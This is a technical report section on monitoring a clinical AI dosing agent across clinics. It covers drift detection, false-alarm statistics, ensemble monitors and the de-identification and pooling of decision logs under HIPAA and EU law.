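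The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It limits the expected share of alarms that are false, instead of trying to prevent every false alarm. The team ranks the month's results from least to most likely to arise by chance, and the threshold rises down the list, from 0.025% for the first to 0.25% for the tenth. This suits an agent that runs the same version everywhere, because a bad update can affect many clinics at once. If ten clinics each have a result just under 0.25%, all ten count as alarms, though none would under Bonferroni.

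CUSUMs also help limit false alarms. If all 200 charts behaved like the override chart, they would produce about 36 false alarms a year at level 5 and fewer than two at level 8. A CUSUM accounts for constant checking, but a team that ran an ordinary 5% test every day and acted on the first positive result would have far more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. *What Changed?* (2026) warns that such repeated testing turns uncertain cases into confident alarms that are close to random.

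Correcting for multiple tests is easy to neglect. Luis and colleagues simulated 5,000 histories for each chart to set a 5% false-alarm rate, but they ran separate charts for each X-ray finding, in both directions of change and for two products, without correcting for the number of charts. They found four drift signals, including one for a mass in the centre of the chest, and acknowledge that some may be due to chance. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 80 charts would produce four false signals on average. The vendors did not update either model during the study, so model updates cannot explain any real drift.

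All these corrections delay detection most for small groups of patients. If 2% of the agent's recommendations are for patients with severe kidney disease, each clinic sees six such recommendations a month. Detecting a rise from 8% to 12% in this group would take one clinic about six years at level 5, and all twenty clinics together nearly four months. At level 8, the twenty clinics would need more than six months.

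Lowering the warning level for small groups makes chance alarms more common. In the Bern intensive-care pilot described in *A global log for medical AI*, a CUSUM tracked the gap in BEACON's accuracy between men and women over 18-day periods. It reached 0.231, just past its warning level of 0.225, then fell back. The researchers attributed the spike to small numbers of patients in some periods. This seems likely, but someone still had to look into it. For the kidney patients, it is probably best to pool their data and have clinicians review a larger share of their cases.

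### Signals that need no outcome

The team can often detect a change before any patient outcome is available. The earliest signals are also the hardest to interpret.

| Signal | Typical delay | A harmless reason for an alarm | A problem it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data and failed look-ups | Minutes | A clinic stops ordering a test that few patients need | A wrong dose based on complete data |
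| Input drift | Days | More older patients, whom the agent handles well | A faulty update while the patients stay the same |
| Disagreement between models | Seconds for one case, days for a trend | The second model is wrong | An error that both models make |
| Overrides | Hours to days | Clinicians become stricter | Errors that clinicians approve |
| Blinded review | Weeks | Reviewers become stricter | Rare errors outside the sample |
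| Patient outcomes | Weeks to months | Winter illness | Harm after the follow-up period ends |

Input drift is a change in the data that reaches the agent, such as older patients or fewer potassium results. Dolin and colleagues distinguish *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change but their relationship to the correct answer doesn't, from *concept drift*, in which that relationship changes. Enrolling more 80-year-olds at the clinics would cause covariate shift. A new guideline that lowers the target blood pressure would cause concept drift, because the right dose changes for the same patient, and a monitor that looks only at inputs won't detect it.

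A common measure of input drift is the population stability index, which divides a variable such as age into bins and compares the share of patients in each bin with an earlier period. The index needs plenty of data to avoid false alarms. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) drew daily batches from an unchanging set of US census records, so every alarm was false. With 50 records a day, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 records it raised one on 12 days, with 200 on fewer than two, and with 300 on none. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions directly, gave false alarms on fewer than 0.5 days per month on average at every batch size.

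A single clinic has about ten recommendations a day, so it would need three or four weeks of data before the index was usable. All twenty clinics together reach 200 recommendations in a day. Singh also concludes that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduces false alarms but misses more drift. This trade-off is real, but the detailed results list the same false-alarm counts with and without the correction, so they are poor evidence of how large the trade-off is.

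For images, Luis and colleagues used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a neural network produces to summarise an image. They flagged 78 of 898 X-rays as having unusual embeddings, and most of those 78 had a quality problem such as bad positioning. The count is not very informative, because their method set the threshold near the 90th percentile and would flag nearly a tenth of any collection. But finding badly positioned X-rays is useful because staff can repeat them.

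This analysis was possible for only one of the two trusts, because the platform had deleted the other's raw monitoring data after 30 days. A clinic whose CUSUM takes six weeks to raise an alarm needs to keep its data for longer than 30 days.

### Input drift and real loss of performance

The most useful figure would be the share of input-drift alarms that precede worse care. Recent research doesn't report that share, only individual cases. In some, performance fell as the inputs drifted, and in others the drift was harmless.

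The best clinical evidence comes from *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), a Toronto study of a model that predicted deaths in hospital within two weeks. The study used records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals. Its detector looked for changes in the distribution of the model's predictions, so it did not need to know who died. At one hospital, it detected changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests, BNP (for heart failure) and D-dimer (for clots). Both changes coincided with worse model performance in several patient groups. After the BNP change, the area under the curve fell sharply, by 0.26, for patients with diseases of the nervous system.

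The detector found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage. It also found none over the COVID-19 period as a whole, but it did find one in April 2020, during the first wave. A team that compared only long periods would have missed it. Subasri and colleagues chose these events because they expected trouble, so we can't tell from their results how often an unexpected alarm would be right.

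*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) found a statistically significant association between data shifts and performance changes in a Boston hospital's records from 2008 to 2019. The pattern came mainly from one event, the switch from one version of the international diagnosis codes to the next. The study is therefore only weak evidence about drift in general, though it supports well the claim that coding changes can harm a model.

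Harmless shifts can also set off alarms. *WATCH* (2025) introduced a shift into data from a US survey of medical spending. A standard monitor raised an alarm, even though the model's prediction ranges still contained the true value at least as often as intended. A monitor that adapted to the new inputs raised no alarm. *What Changed?* reports similar results on artificial data. Detectors that tracked a model's errors raised alarms when only the inputs had changed, even after the researchers had tuned them to give no false alarms on stable data. Retraining the model in response to those alarms would have been unnecessary.

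*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that performance alone was a poor guide to whether the data had drifted. A model's average performance can also stay the same while it does much worse for a small group. In the New York attendance pilot in *A global log for medical AI*, evening appointments made up 0.07% of all predictions and included far more women's health visits than other times of day. The model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of these evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%.

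An input-drift alarm should prompt a check of the affected patients, but it is too weak a reason to stop the agent. For example, if the share of patients over 80 doubles at one clinic, clinicians could review 50 of those cases within a week, long before outcomes are known.

### Stanford's Ensembled Monitoring Model

Comparing an agent's answers with those of other models tests the answers as well as the inputs. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that does this for software that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The monitor, called the Ensembled Monitoring Model, consists of five neural networks with different designs, each trained on up to 18,370 public scans to detect bleeding. For every new scan, it counts how many of the five agree with the main AI. It doesn't need access to the main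 AI's inner workings, so a hospital can use it with a commercial product.

The researchers tested it on 2,919 scans from Stanford, 45% of which showed bleeding. The main AI was a commercial product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration.

| | Main AI correct | Main AI wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

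Disagreement among the six models was a useful warning, since it accompanied 454 of the 592 errors, or 77%. But the models were unanimous in the other 138 errors. The published counts, taken with the totals for the whole test set, imply that 117 of these were missed bleeds. The bleeds were mostly very faint, or the scan had features that mimicked bleeding. Fang and colleagues worry that unanimity could give clinicians false confidence in such cases.

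Flagging every disagreement would interrupt radiologists too often, so the researchers set stricter thresholds. If the main AI reported a bleed, the monitor advised caution when at most two of the five networks agreed. If the main AI reported no bleed, the monitor advised caution only when none of them agreed.

The value of these warnings depended on how common bleeding was. When the AI reported a bleed and 5% of patients had one, reviewing the flagged cases improved accuracy by a relative 38%, and 0.14% of cases were false alarms. When the AI reported no bleed, the improvement was 0.41%, with 1.4% false alarms. The calculation assumes that radiologists always read flagged scans correctly, which is optimistic for faint bleeds.

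Each new task needs its own labelled training data. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a Stanford policy brief by Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), also reports differences in performance by gender, age and race. The researchers suggest tracking the level of agreement over weeks or months to detect drift, but did not test this.

The twenty clinics could adapt the idea by having a second model propose a dose without seeing the agent's answer. If the two usually differ on 10% of cases and begin to differ on 15%, something has changed, though it could be either model. The second model should come from a different vendor, because two versions of the same model are more likely to share mistakes. Models from different vendors can still make the same mistake, so cases where they agree should remain eligible for the random audit.

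### Agents that write free text

Drift detectors usually compare columns of numbers or categories, and Dolin and colleagues leave language models out of their proposal. The blood-pressure agent writes text, but much of its output is easy to count. The team can run CUSUMs on the share of recommendations that raise a dose, name a particular drug or escalate, and on the share of cases with missing data. Embeddings can summarise notes as well as images, so the team can also use them to check whether the text that reaches the agent is changing.

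Running the same case through a model several times can reveal unstable answers. In a San Diego pilot from *A global log for medical AI*, a language model answered questions about patients' charts for a report on sepsis care, and the software ran each question several times. Pairs of answers to the same question agreed 95.4% of the time on average. Agreement was 98.9% on where a patient went after leaving hospital, which is usually written in the chart, but only 88.4% on whether the patient had severe sepsis. The model contradicted itself at least once for 36.6% of patients on whether a note showed that the patient had already left.

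A sudden fall in agreement between a model's repeated answers to a fixed set of cases would be a good reason to check for a model update. High agreement is less informative because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

The team can't tell from any of this whether an explanation is sound or whether it omits a warning about potassium. Clinicians can't read 6,000 explanations a month, so the team might have another language model grade them. The San Diego results are a reason for caution, because grading requires the same kind of chart reading and often the kind of interpretation on which the model there was least consistent.

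The team also has to correct for the grader's mistakes. Suppose it flags 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. If 5% of the agent's recommendations are wrong, the grader will flag 240 wrong ones and 570 correct ones, or 13.5% of the total. The estimated error rate is

(flag rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

or (13.5 − 10) ÷ (80 − 10), which gives 5%. The result is very sensitive to the false-flag rate. If the team believes that this rate is 12% when it is really 10%, the estimate drops to 2.2%. The blinded review of 300 approvals would measure it only to within about 3.5 percentage points, so the grader is a poor way to establish how often the agent is wrong.

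The share of recommendations that the grader flags is better for detecting a change in the agent's error rate than for estimating the rate itself, provided the grader stays the same. If the agent's error rate doubled from 5% to 10%, the flagged share would rise from 13.5% to 17%. But if a vendor updated the grader and it began flagging 14% of correct recommendations instead of 10%, the flagged share would rise to 17.3% with no change in the agent. The team should fix the grader's version where it can, and every month rerun the grader on a few hundred old cases that clinicians have already judged. If it starts flagging more of those cases, the grader has changed.

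## Removing identities from the logs

The clinics have to pool their logs to detect problems in small groups, such as patients with severe kidney disease. Before they do, they have to make sure that nobody who receives the logs can identify the patients. Most ways of doing this also remove information about safety, and how much remains depends largely on the order in which a clinic does the work.

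Deleting names and record numbers is not enough, because the details that remain can identify someone in combination, even if none does so alone. A detail of this kind, such as an age or a postcode, is called a *quasi-identifier*. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code together single out 87% of people in the United States. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, put the figure at 63%.

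A decision log has further quasi-identifiers, including the time of a visit, a rare diagnosis and anything a clinician typed. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a body of EU privacy regulators, give the example of CCTV footage of a street. Many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person in a suit has a dog. Similarly, a clinic may have thirty patients in their eighties and two with the rare muscle disease myasthenia gravis, but only one in both groups.

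### k-anonymity

A dataset is *k-anonymous* if each combination of quasi-identifiers in it belongs to at least *k* people. The usual way to do this is to replace exact values with broader ones, as in this example with six patients.

| Exact age and town | Released age band and district | Admitted to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 81, Town A | 80 or over, north | Yes |
| 83, Town A | 80 or over, north | Yes |
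| 88, Town B | 80 or over, north | Yes |
| 62, Town B | 60–79, north | No |
| 67, Town A | 60–79, north | Yes |
| 74, Town B | 60–79, north | No |

The exact values single out all six patients, so *k* is 1. In the released version *k* is 3, so a neighbour of the 83-year-old can't tell which of the first three rows is the patient's. But all three of those patients went into hospital, so the neighbour still learns that the 83-year-old did. To prevent this, each group also needs some variety in the sensitive column.

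Groups shrink quickly as the clinic adds details. One clinic's 300 monthly recommendations, divided into ten age bands and two sexes, give an average of 15 per group. Dividing them again by working day creates about 400 groups. Even if patients were equally likely to fall into any group, nearly half the recommendations would be alone in their group.

Repeat visits make patients easier to identify. The EDPB counts everything known to relate to one person as a single record, so twelve monthly entries under the same patient code form one long record that is probably unlike anyone else's. Using a new code for each entry unlinks the entries, but then the monitoring team can't tell twelve patients from one patient seen twelve times, so it can't apply the rule of three properly. The clinic can instead share a count, such as "third recommendation for this patient".

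### The American tests

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, provides two ways to de-identify a record. The first, *Safe Harbor*, is a checklist. The clinic removes 18 kinds of identifier that relate to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members:

- names
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover
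- every part of a date except the year, for dates such as birth, admission and death, with all ages over 89 merged into one group
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- social security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers
- web and IP addresses
- biometric data, such as fingerprints, and full-face photographs
- any other unique number, characteristic or code.

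The clinic must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.

The second way is *expert determination*. Someone with suitable statistical training has to conclude, and document, that there is only a "very small" risk that an expected recipient could identify the patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. HIPAA sets no numerical threshold for this risk.

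Safe Harbor is predictable but suits monitoring badly, because it removes the exact dates that a control chart needs and allows a rare diagnosis to remain. An expert might allow the week of the decision but insist on removing the diagnosis, which would be better for both monitoring and privacy. HIPAA also permits a *limited data set* for purposes that include research and a provider's own quality work. This keeps full dates and towns but still counts as protected health information, and the recipient has to sign an agreement on its use.

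### The European line between pseudonymised and anonymised data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no checklist of identifiers to remove. It distinguishes anonymised data, which fall outside the regulation, from pseudonymised data, in which codes replace direct identifiers but someone can still link the codes to people. The clinic that holds the link must treat pseudonymised data as personal. Until recently, the obligations of a recipient without the link were less clear.

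The Court of Justice (2025) addressed this in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had invited comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, that nobody had told them comments would go to Deloitte.

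The Court held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. If the coding effectively prevents a recipient from identifying people, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because that duty applies when an organisation collects the data and depends on whether that organisation, not the recipient, can identify them. The case concerned the privacy rules for EU institutions, and the EDPB's draft guidelines apply the same reasoning to the GDPR.

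Whether the pooled logs are personal data therefore depends on who receives them and in what role. If the agent's vendor analyses them on the clinics' instructions, the EDPB would judge the data from the clinics' point of view, so they remain personal even if the vendor can't identify anyone. If an independent research institute receives them and decides for itself what to study, their status depends on whether the institute can identify patients.

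To test that ability, the EDPB proposes three criteria:

- *No record isolation*: no combination of values is unique to one person.
- *No linkage*: nobody can match the records with information about the same people held elsewhere.
- *No inference*: nobody can deduce something about a particular person that depends on that person's own data. The neighbour in the earlier example could.

Data that meet all three criteria count as anonymous. Data that fail any of them need further analysis, because the chance of identification must be insignificant but need not be zero. A blood-pressure reading is relatively safe on the second criterion because it varies from day to day, whereas a hospital admission on a known date is less safe because it also appears in the hospital's records.

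Under the draft guidelines, a contract in which the recipient promises not to identify anyone can also only supplement technical protection. If one patient in a file remains identifiable, the clinic has to treat the whole file as personal data unless it handles the identifiable part separately. Public consultation on the draft was due to close on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

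### The proposed change to the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026), information would not be personal for an organisation that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. It also would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

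The second rule could matter a great deal for pooled logs. Suppose a research institute can't identify anyone in the logs but is likely to pass them to a hospital that could match them to its own admissions. The logs would not be personal data for the institute under the Commission's text, but they would be personal data for both the institute and the hospital under the EDPB's draft guidelines.

The EDPB and the EDPS objected in February 2026 that the proposal would narrow the definition further than the Court had. The National Law Review article argues that the two bodies read the ruling too broadly. The Commission also proposed criteria for deciding when pseudonymised data fall outside the GDPR for certain organisations. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus* suggests that these criteria could cover health data held by a certified research body with no practical or legal way to identify patients.

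Member states have rejected the new definition. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that it keeps the existing definition. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) adds that a new Article 25a would explain when pseudonymised data are personal, in line with the Court's ruling. On 24 November, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported that negotiations were still waiting for the European Parliament to adopt its position. For now, the clinics have to work with the existing definition and the Court's reading of it.

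### One log entry, before and after

Suppose the agent recommends raising an 83-year-old man's lisinopril from 10 to 20 milligrams. His clinician, Dr Hale, rejects the change because the patient hasn't been taking his current tablets. The patient starts taking them again, and eleven days later he goes into hospital after a fall. The table compares two ways of preparing this entry for sharing. In the middle column, the clinic only deletes and merges details, while in the right-hand column it works out the intervals and codes the reason for the rejection before doing so.

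| Field | Clinic's own log | Deleted and merged | Computed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | K-90877 | None | R-2208, a random code |
| Patient | Man, 83, Town A | Man, 65 or over | Man, 80 or over |
| Conditions | High blood pressure, myasthenia gravis | High blood pressure | High blood pressure, one other relevant condition |
| Version | Model of 3 March, prompt 14 | The same | The same |
| Latest potassium test | 12 February 2026 | 2026 | 15 to 30 days before the recommendation |
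| Recommendation shown | 10 March 2026, 09:20:10 | 2026 | First quarter of 2026 |
| Clinician's response | Dr Hale rejected it at 09:21:34 | Rejected, 2026 | Rejected after 1 to 2 minutes |
| Reason | "Stopped his tablets when his wife died in January. Daughter at the bakery will fill his pill box." | None | Patient not taking the medicine |
| Hospital admission | 21 March 2026, after a fall | 2026, after a fall | 8 to 14 days later, after a fall |

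From the middle column, the monitoring team can't tell how long Dr Hale spent on the case, so this entry looks the same as a rejection after two seconds. The team also can't tell whether the fall came before or after the recommendation, and it can't plot overrides by week.

The wider age band can hide a group for which the agent works badly. Suppose the twenty clinics record 3,000 recommendations a month for patients aged 65 or over. Clinicians override 150 of the 2,500 recommendations for patients under 80 (6%) and 90 of the 500 for those 80 or over (18%). Across the whole band, they override 240 of the 3,000, or 8%, the same rate that simulation predicted.

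Without the comment, the team might assume that Dr Hale thought the dose was too high. If many overrides have the same cause as hers, a more cautious dosing rule won't help. The agent needs data on whether patients have been collecting their prescriptions.

The right-hand column keeps nearly everything the team needs. The clinic has to do this work while it still has the exact dates and the comment, since nobody can calculate an interval from two entries that both read "2026". It also has to use bands, because exact values of 84 seconds, 26 days and 11 days would probably be unique in combination, and a hospital could work out from its own records that 37 days separated the potassium test from the admission.

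Some risk remains because anyone who knows which weeks prompt 14 was in use can tell from the version when the decision took place. The version is therefore a quasi-identifier too, but it has to stay so that the team can trace a fault to an update. A US clinic would need expert determination for this form of the entry because it includes the quarter of the year, which Safe Harbor doesn't allow.

Another common method shifts all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days. This preserves the eleven days between the decision and the fall, but harm from a faulty update on 3 March then appears to be spread throughout the year. The method is therefore useful for studying individual patients but poor for detecting drift.

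A list of coded reasons covers only those that somebody thought of in advance. The five causes of overrides that Singh and colleagues describe would be a good starting list. Someone at each clinic should read the comments entered with every "other" once a month and add a code when a new reason keeps appearing.

### Software that removes names from text

A clinic might want to share the comments themselves after software has removed the identifying details. *Can Zero-Shot Commercial APIs Deliver Regulatory-Grade Clinical Text DeIdentification?* (Kocaman, Santas and colleagues, 2025) compared four products on 48 clinical documents using the F1 score, which combines the share of identifiers a product finds with the share of its detections that are correct. John Snow Labs' product scored 96%, Microsoft's 91%, Amazon's 83% and OpenAI's GPT-4o 79%. The researchers work for John Snow Labs, and 48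 documents is a small sample.

An F1 score reflects both misses and false detections. If a product makes the two errors equally often, a score of 96% means that it misses 4% of identifiers, and a score of 79% means that it misses 21%. If the clinics' override comments contained 300 names, addresses and other identifiers a month, a product with the higher score would miss about 12 of them, and one with the lower score about 63.

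Even removing every personal detail may not be enough, because the rest of the text can still identify the patient. In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2025) used a language model to try to identify patients from notes from Weill Cornell Medicine in New York that de-identification software had already processed. The most effective of the three de-identification tools they tested masked all the personal details they had identified, yet the language model still matched 9% of the notes to the right patient. An attacker without access to the hospital's records would presumably do worse, but the EDPB's list of people who might try to identify patients includes rogue employees, who may have that access.

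Dr Hale's comment contains no name, phone number or address, so a tool that looks for those would leave it unchanged. But anyone in the town could probably identify a man whose wife died in January and whose daughter works at the bakery. Newer language models may be better at spotting such details before a clinic shares them, and also better at using them to identify patients afterwards. For this reason, the EDPB recommends reassessing anonymised data from time to time. The clinics can reassess only data they still control, so they should keep the comments in-house and share the codes.

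### Clinicians are in the data too

HIPAA's Safe Harbor list covers patients and the people around them, so a US clinic can leave a doctor's name in a record that legally counts as de-identified. European law protects clinicians' personal data too. The EDPB explains that a car's service record can be data about the mechanic if someone uses it to judge the mechanic's productivity. Location data that a taxi company collects to plan routes can also show when drivers take breaks. A log of how many seconds a doctor spent on each decision could similarly be used to judge the doctor.

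Override comments are also personal data about the clinicians who write them. In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice found that a personal opinion is necessarily closely linked to its author, so nobody has to analyse its content, purpose or effect to establish the link. If Dr Hale writes that the agent "ignores frailty again", the comment is her data as well as her patient's. The clinics therefore have to tell both clinicians and patients who will receive their data. Following the Court's reasoning, they have to do so when they collect the data, even if the recipient will never be able to identify anyone.

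Clinicians may still be identifiable after their names are removed. At a clinic with five clinicians, perhaps only one works on Tuesday mornings. The pooled entries should therefore leave out the clinician's code, the weekday and the time of day. Without these details, the team can no longer spot a clinician who approves everything. Publishing each clinic's highest approval rate would not solve this, because colleagues could easily guess whose it was. Each clinic has to look for this pattern itself, under the access restrictions described earlier.

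### Who keeps the linkage key

The random code R-2208 is useful only if someone can still connect it to the patient, using a table or secret called a linkage key. Suppose analysts studying the pooled data find 40 cases in which the agent seems to have missed an old potassium result while using prompt 14. Those patients may need a blood test this week. The twenty clinics can use the key to look them up, an average of two patients per clinic. If the key is gone, the clinics have to search about 4,000 entries from the three weeks in which the prompt was in use, and if they have also deleted the identifiable logs, they can't find the patients.

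The key also lets a clinic add harms that are discovered later, such as a death that takes months to reach the register. European Law Blog's *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation* describes pseudonymisation as a trade-off between data protection goals, since it can preserve confidentiality while making records easier to link. The clinics want to link records only to investigate harm.

HIPAA allows a clinic to keep such a code in de-identified data if it doesn't derive the code from information about the patient and doesn't disclose how to reverse it. This rules out the common shortcut of running the medical record number through a public scrambling formula called a hash. Anyone who knows the formula can recover a six-digit record number by applying it to all one million possibilities and seeing which result matches. The EDPB likewise regards data with easily reversible codes as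 clearly not anonymous.

The clinic is the obvious choice to hold the key because it already knows its patients, so the key gives it little new power. But the clinic may close or change its record system, and it has a motive to delay when an investigation concerns its own mistakes. An independent body, such as a health authority, would avoid both problems and could recognise a patient who attends two clinics. But a single break-in there could expose the patients of all twenty clinics. The vendor should not hold the key, because it could then identify every patient and it has a stake in what an investigation finds.

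A sensible arrangement is for each clinic to keep its own key and deposit an encrypted copy with an independent body, which can open it only if the clinic closes or refuses to investigate. When analysts find a suspicious entry, they send its code to the clinic and explain their concern. Two people at the clinic approve the search, a clinician reads the chart, and the clinic sends back a coded finding such as "medicine probably contributed". The clinic never sends the analysts a name. This arrangement also helps with the European test for personal data, because the EDPB counts any legal right to obtain identifying information as a means someone is reasonably likely to use. If the analysts had a legal right to demand names, the data would be personal in their hands as well.

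The clinics also need to decide how long to keep the key. They should keep it for at least the longest follow-up period, plus the time late records and complaints take to arrive. While the key exists, the entries remain personal data for the clinic, which has to protect them accordingly.

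## Combining data across clinics and vendors

Pooling the twenty clinics' data makes rare failures easier to spot and explain. The monitoring team needs several cases before it can tell what they have in common, such as a particular pair of medicines. If the blood-pressure agent makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 recommendations, the twenty clinics together will collect five cases in about eight months, while a single clinic would need about fourteen years.

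Pooling data from several vendors can also help locate a fault. If two vendors build their agents on the same language model and both agents start making the error in the same week, the model is the likely cause. If only one agent does, the cause is more likely to be that vendor's prompt or tools.

### What an average hides

Dolin and colleagues list reliance on coarse averages among the weaknesses of current monitoring, and an average pooled across all clinics is the coarsest. Suppose clinicians at one of the twenty clinics override 60 of 300 recommendations, or 20%, because a faulty connection is feeding the agent old potassium results. The other nineteen clinics record 420 overrides, which brings the total to 480 out of 6,000, exactly the 8% that simulation predicted. At that rate, a single clinic's count would usually fall between about 15 and 33, so the team would notice the problem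 at once if it looked at each clinic separately.

A change in case mix can even reverse a trend. In the next example, a new geriatric service takes over care of most of the frail patients, and the agent gets worse at the same time.

| | Overrides before | Overrides after |
|---|---|---|
| Frail patients | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 140 of 400 (35%) |
| Other patients | 200 of 5,000 (4%) | 280 of 5,600 (5%) |
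| All patients | 480 of 6,000 (8%) | 420 of 6,000 (7%) |

The override rate rises in both groups but falls overall, because a smaller share of the recommendations now concerns frail patients. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The team can correct for it by applying the new rates to the old case mix. With 1,000 frail patients at 35% and 5,000 others at 5%, there would have been 600 overrides, a rate of 10%. This works only if every clinic reports its overrides separately for frail patients and defines frailty in the same way.

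### Shared definitions

Earlier, one clinic's override rate ranged from 4.7% to 27% depending on what it counted. If twenty clinics each choose their own rule, their total has no clear meaning. They need to agree on at least these terms:

| Term | What the clinics have to settle | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Whether a redraft for the same visit counts again | An agent that redrafts often appears to make more recommendations |
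| Override | Which edits are material | A clinic that counts every small edit looks like the worst one |
| Severe event | Which test results and admissions qualify, and who decides | One clinic reports every raised potassium result and another only the life-threatening ones |
| Follow-up period | Whether it starts at approval or at the first dose | The same admission counts at one clinic and not at another |
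| Version | One name for each combination of model, prompt and tools | A faulty update appears under three names, each with too few cases to notice |

Override data is harder to combine when clinics use different vendors' products. When a patient's readings conflict, one agent may escalate the case while another recommends a referral, which a clinician can override. The two agents' behaviour would be nearly the same, but only the second case would count towards the override rate.

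The chest X-ray study by Luis and colleagues had a similar problem. Its two commercial products reported different lists of findings, and the researchers did not try to match them. Readers could accept a product's output only if they agreed with every finding on its list, so a longer list alone could make a product look worse. If readers agree with each finding 97% of the time, independently of the others, they will accept 86% of outputs with five findings but only 74% of outputs with ten.

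Before the clinics pool real data, they could run the same 50 fictional cases through each site's software. Any difference in the counts would come from the definitions or the software.

### Suppressing small counts

The simplest way to protect patients in shared figures is to withhold small counts. If a table reports one severe event among patients over 80 at a named clinic, a neighbour may know who the patient was. A typical rule replaces any count below 11 with "under 11".

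This rule can hide a serious problem. If each of the twenty clinics has three severe events in a month, every clinic reports "under 11". The entries show only that the total is between 0 and 200, when it is actually 60. If each clinic normally has one such event a month, severe events have tripled without changing the published table.

The clinics should therefore add their counts together before suppressing any small numbers, since a total of 60 is large enough to publish. But someone then has to receive the twenty small counts.

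Suppression can also fail to protect patients, because readers can sometimes work out a missing number. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives an example from research on its Claude chatbot. If 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium, the remaining one must belong in the suppressed "high" category. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person or group. In a clinic's table, the missing number could represent one patient's hospital admission, so the clinic should withhold a second number.

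Comparing two totals can also reveal a single clinic's count. If one table shows 60 severe events at twenty clinics and another shows 57 at nineteen of them, the clinic missing from the second table had three.

### Federated monitoring

In federated monitoring, each clinic keeps its patient records on site and shares only summary statistics. The coordinator sends every clinic the same program, which uses the shared definitions. Each clinic runs the program on its own decision log, checks the results for small counts, and sends back figures such as "24 overrides in 300 reviewed recommendations". The coordinator then combines the figures and compares the clinics.

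The coordinator can add up counts from different clinics, but can't combine some other statistics, such as medians, this way. To work out the median review time for all twenty clinics, it needs each clinic to send the number of reviews in each time band. A combined CUSUM, the running score described earlier, needs only daily counts of overrides and acceptances. But a clinic has about ten recommendations a day and often no overrides, so these counts are small enough that suppression would remove them.

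In Luis and colleagues' test of the monitoring service FAMOS, each hospital trust ran the two X-ray products and the monitoring software on its own network and sent only aggregated figures to a central dashboard. One trust processed 898 past X-rays and the other 564, and results took an average of 20 seconds to reach the dashboard. The four readers at each trust, two for each product, held their ten sessions over three months.

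The rise in readers' agreement with the AI described earlier, from 70% to about 83%, occurred at only one trust. At the other, agreement stayed at around 70%. A simple average of the two would misleadingly show a rise from about 71% to 76%, which occurred at neither. Working conditions may explain the difference. At the trust where agreement was stable, most readers were experienced radiographers with dedicated time for the task, while at the other most were trainee radiologists who fitted it around their clinical duties.

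FAMOS is good evidence that two hospitals can run such a system without moving patient records. It is much weaker evidence that federated monitoring makes patients safer, because the X-rays were old and nobody acted on the alarms. The study also did not test whether the combined figures could reveal a fault that one trust would have missed, and it could not have done so for two of its three kinds of monitoring because one trust lost raw data. The risk of such a loss is greater in a federated system because there is no central copy. Several of the researchers are affiliated with Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

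### Secure aggregation

In ordinary federated monitoring, the coordinator still sees each clinic's counts. With secure aggregation, it sees only their sum. In one common method, every pair of clinics agrees on a secret random number, which one clinic adds to its count and the other subtracts.

Suppose three clinics have 3, 1 and 5 severe events. The first and second clinics share the number 412, the first and third share 77, and the second and third share 530.

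| Clinic | Calculation | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 + 412 + 77 | 492 |
| Second | 1 − 412 + 530 | 119 |
| Third | 5 − 77 − 530 | −602 |
| Sum | | 9 |

The random numbers cancel, so the coordinator learns that there were nine events but not where they occurred. In practice, the software uses much larger numbers and makes them wrap around, like the hours on a clock, so that a clinic's message reveals nothing about its count. If a clinic goes offline halfway through, its random numbers no longer cancel and the sum is meaningless, so working systems need a way to recover.

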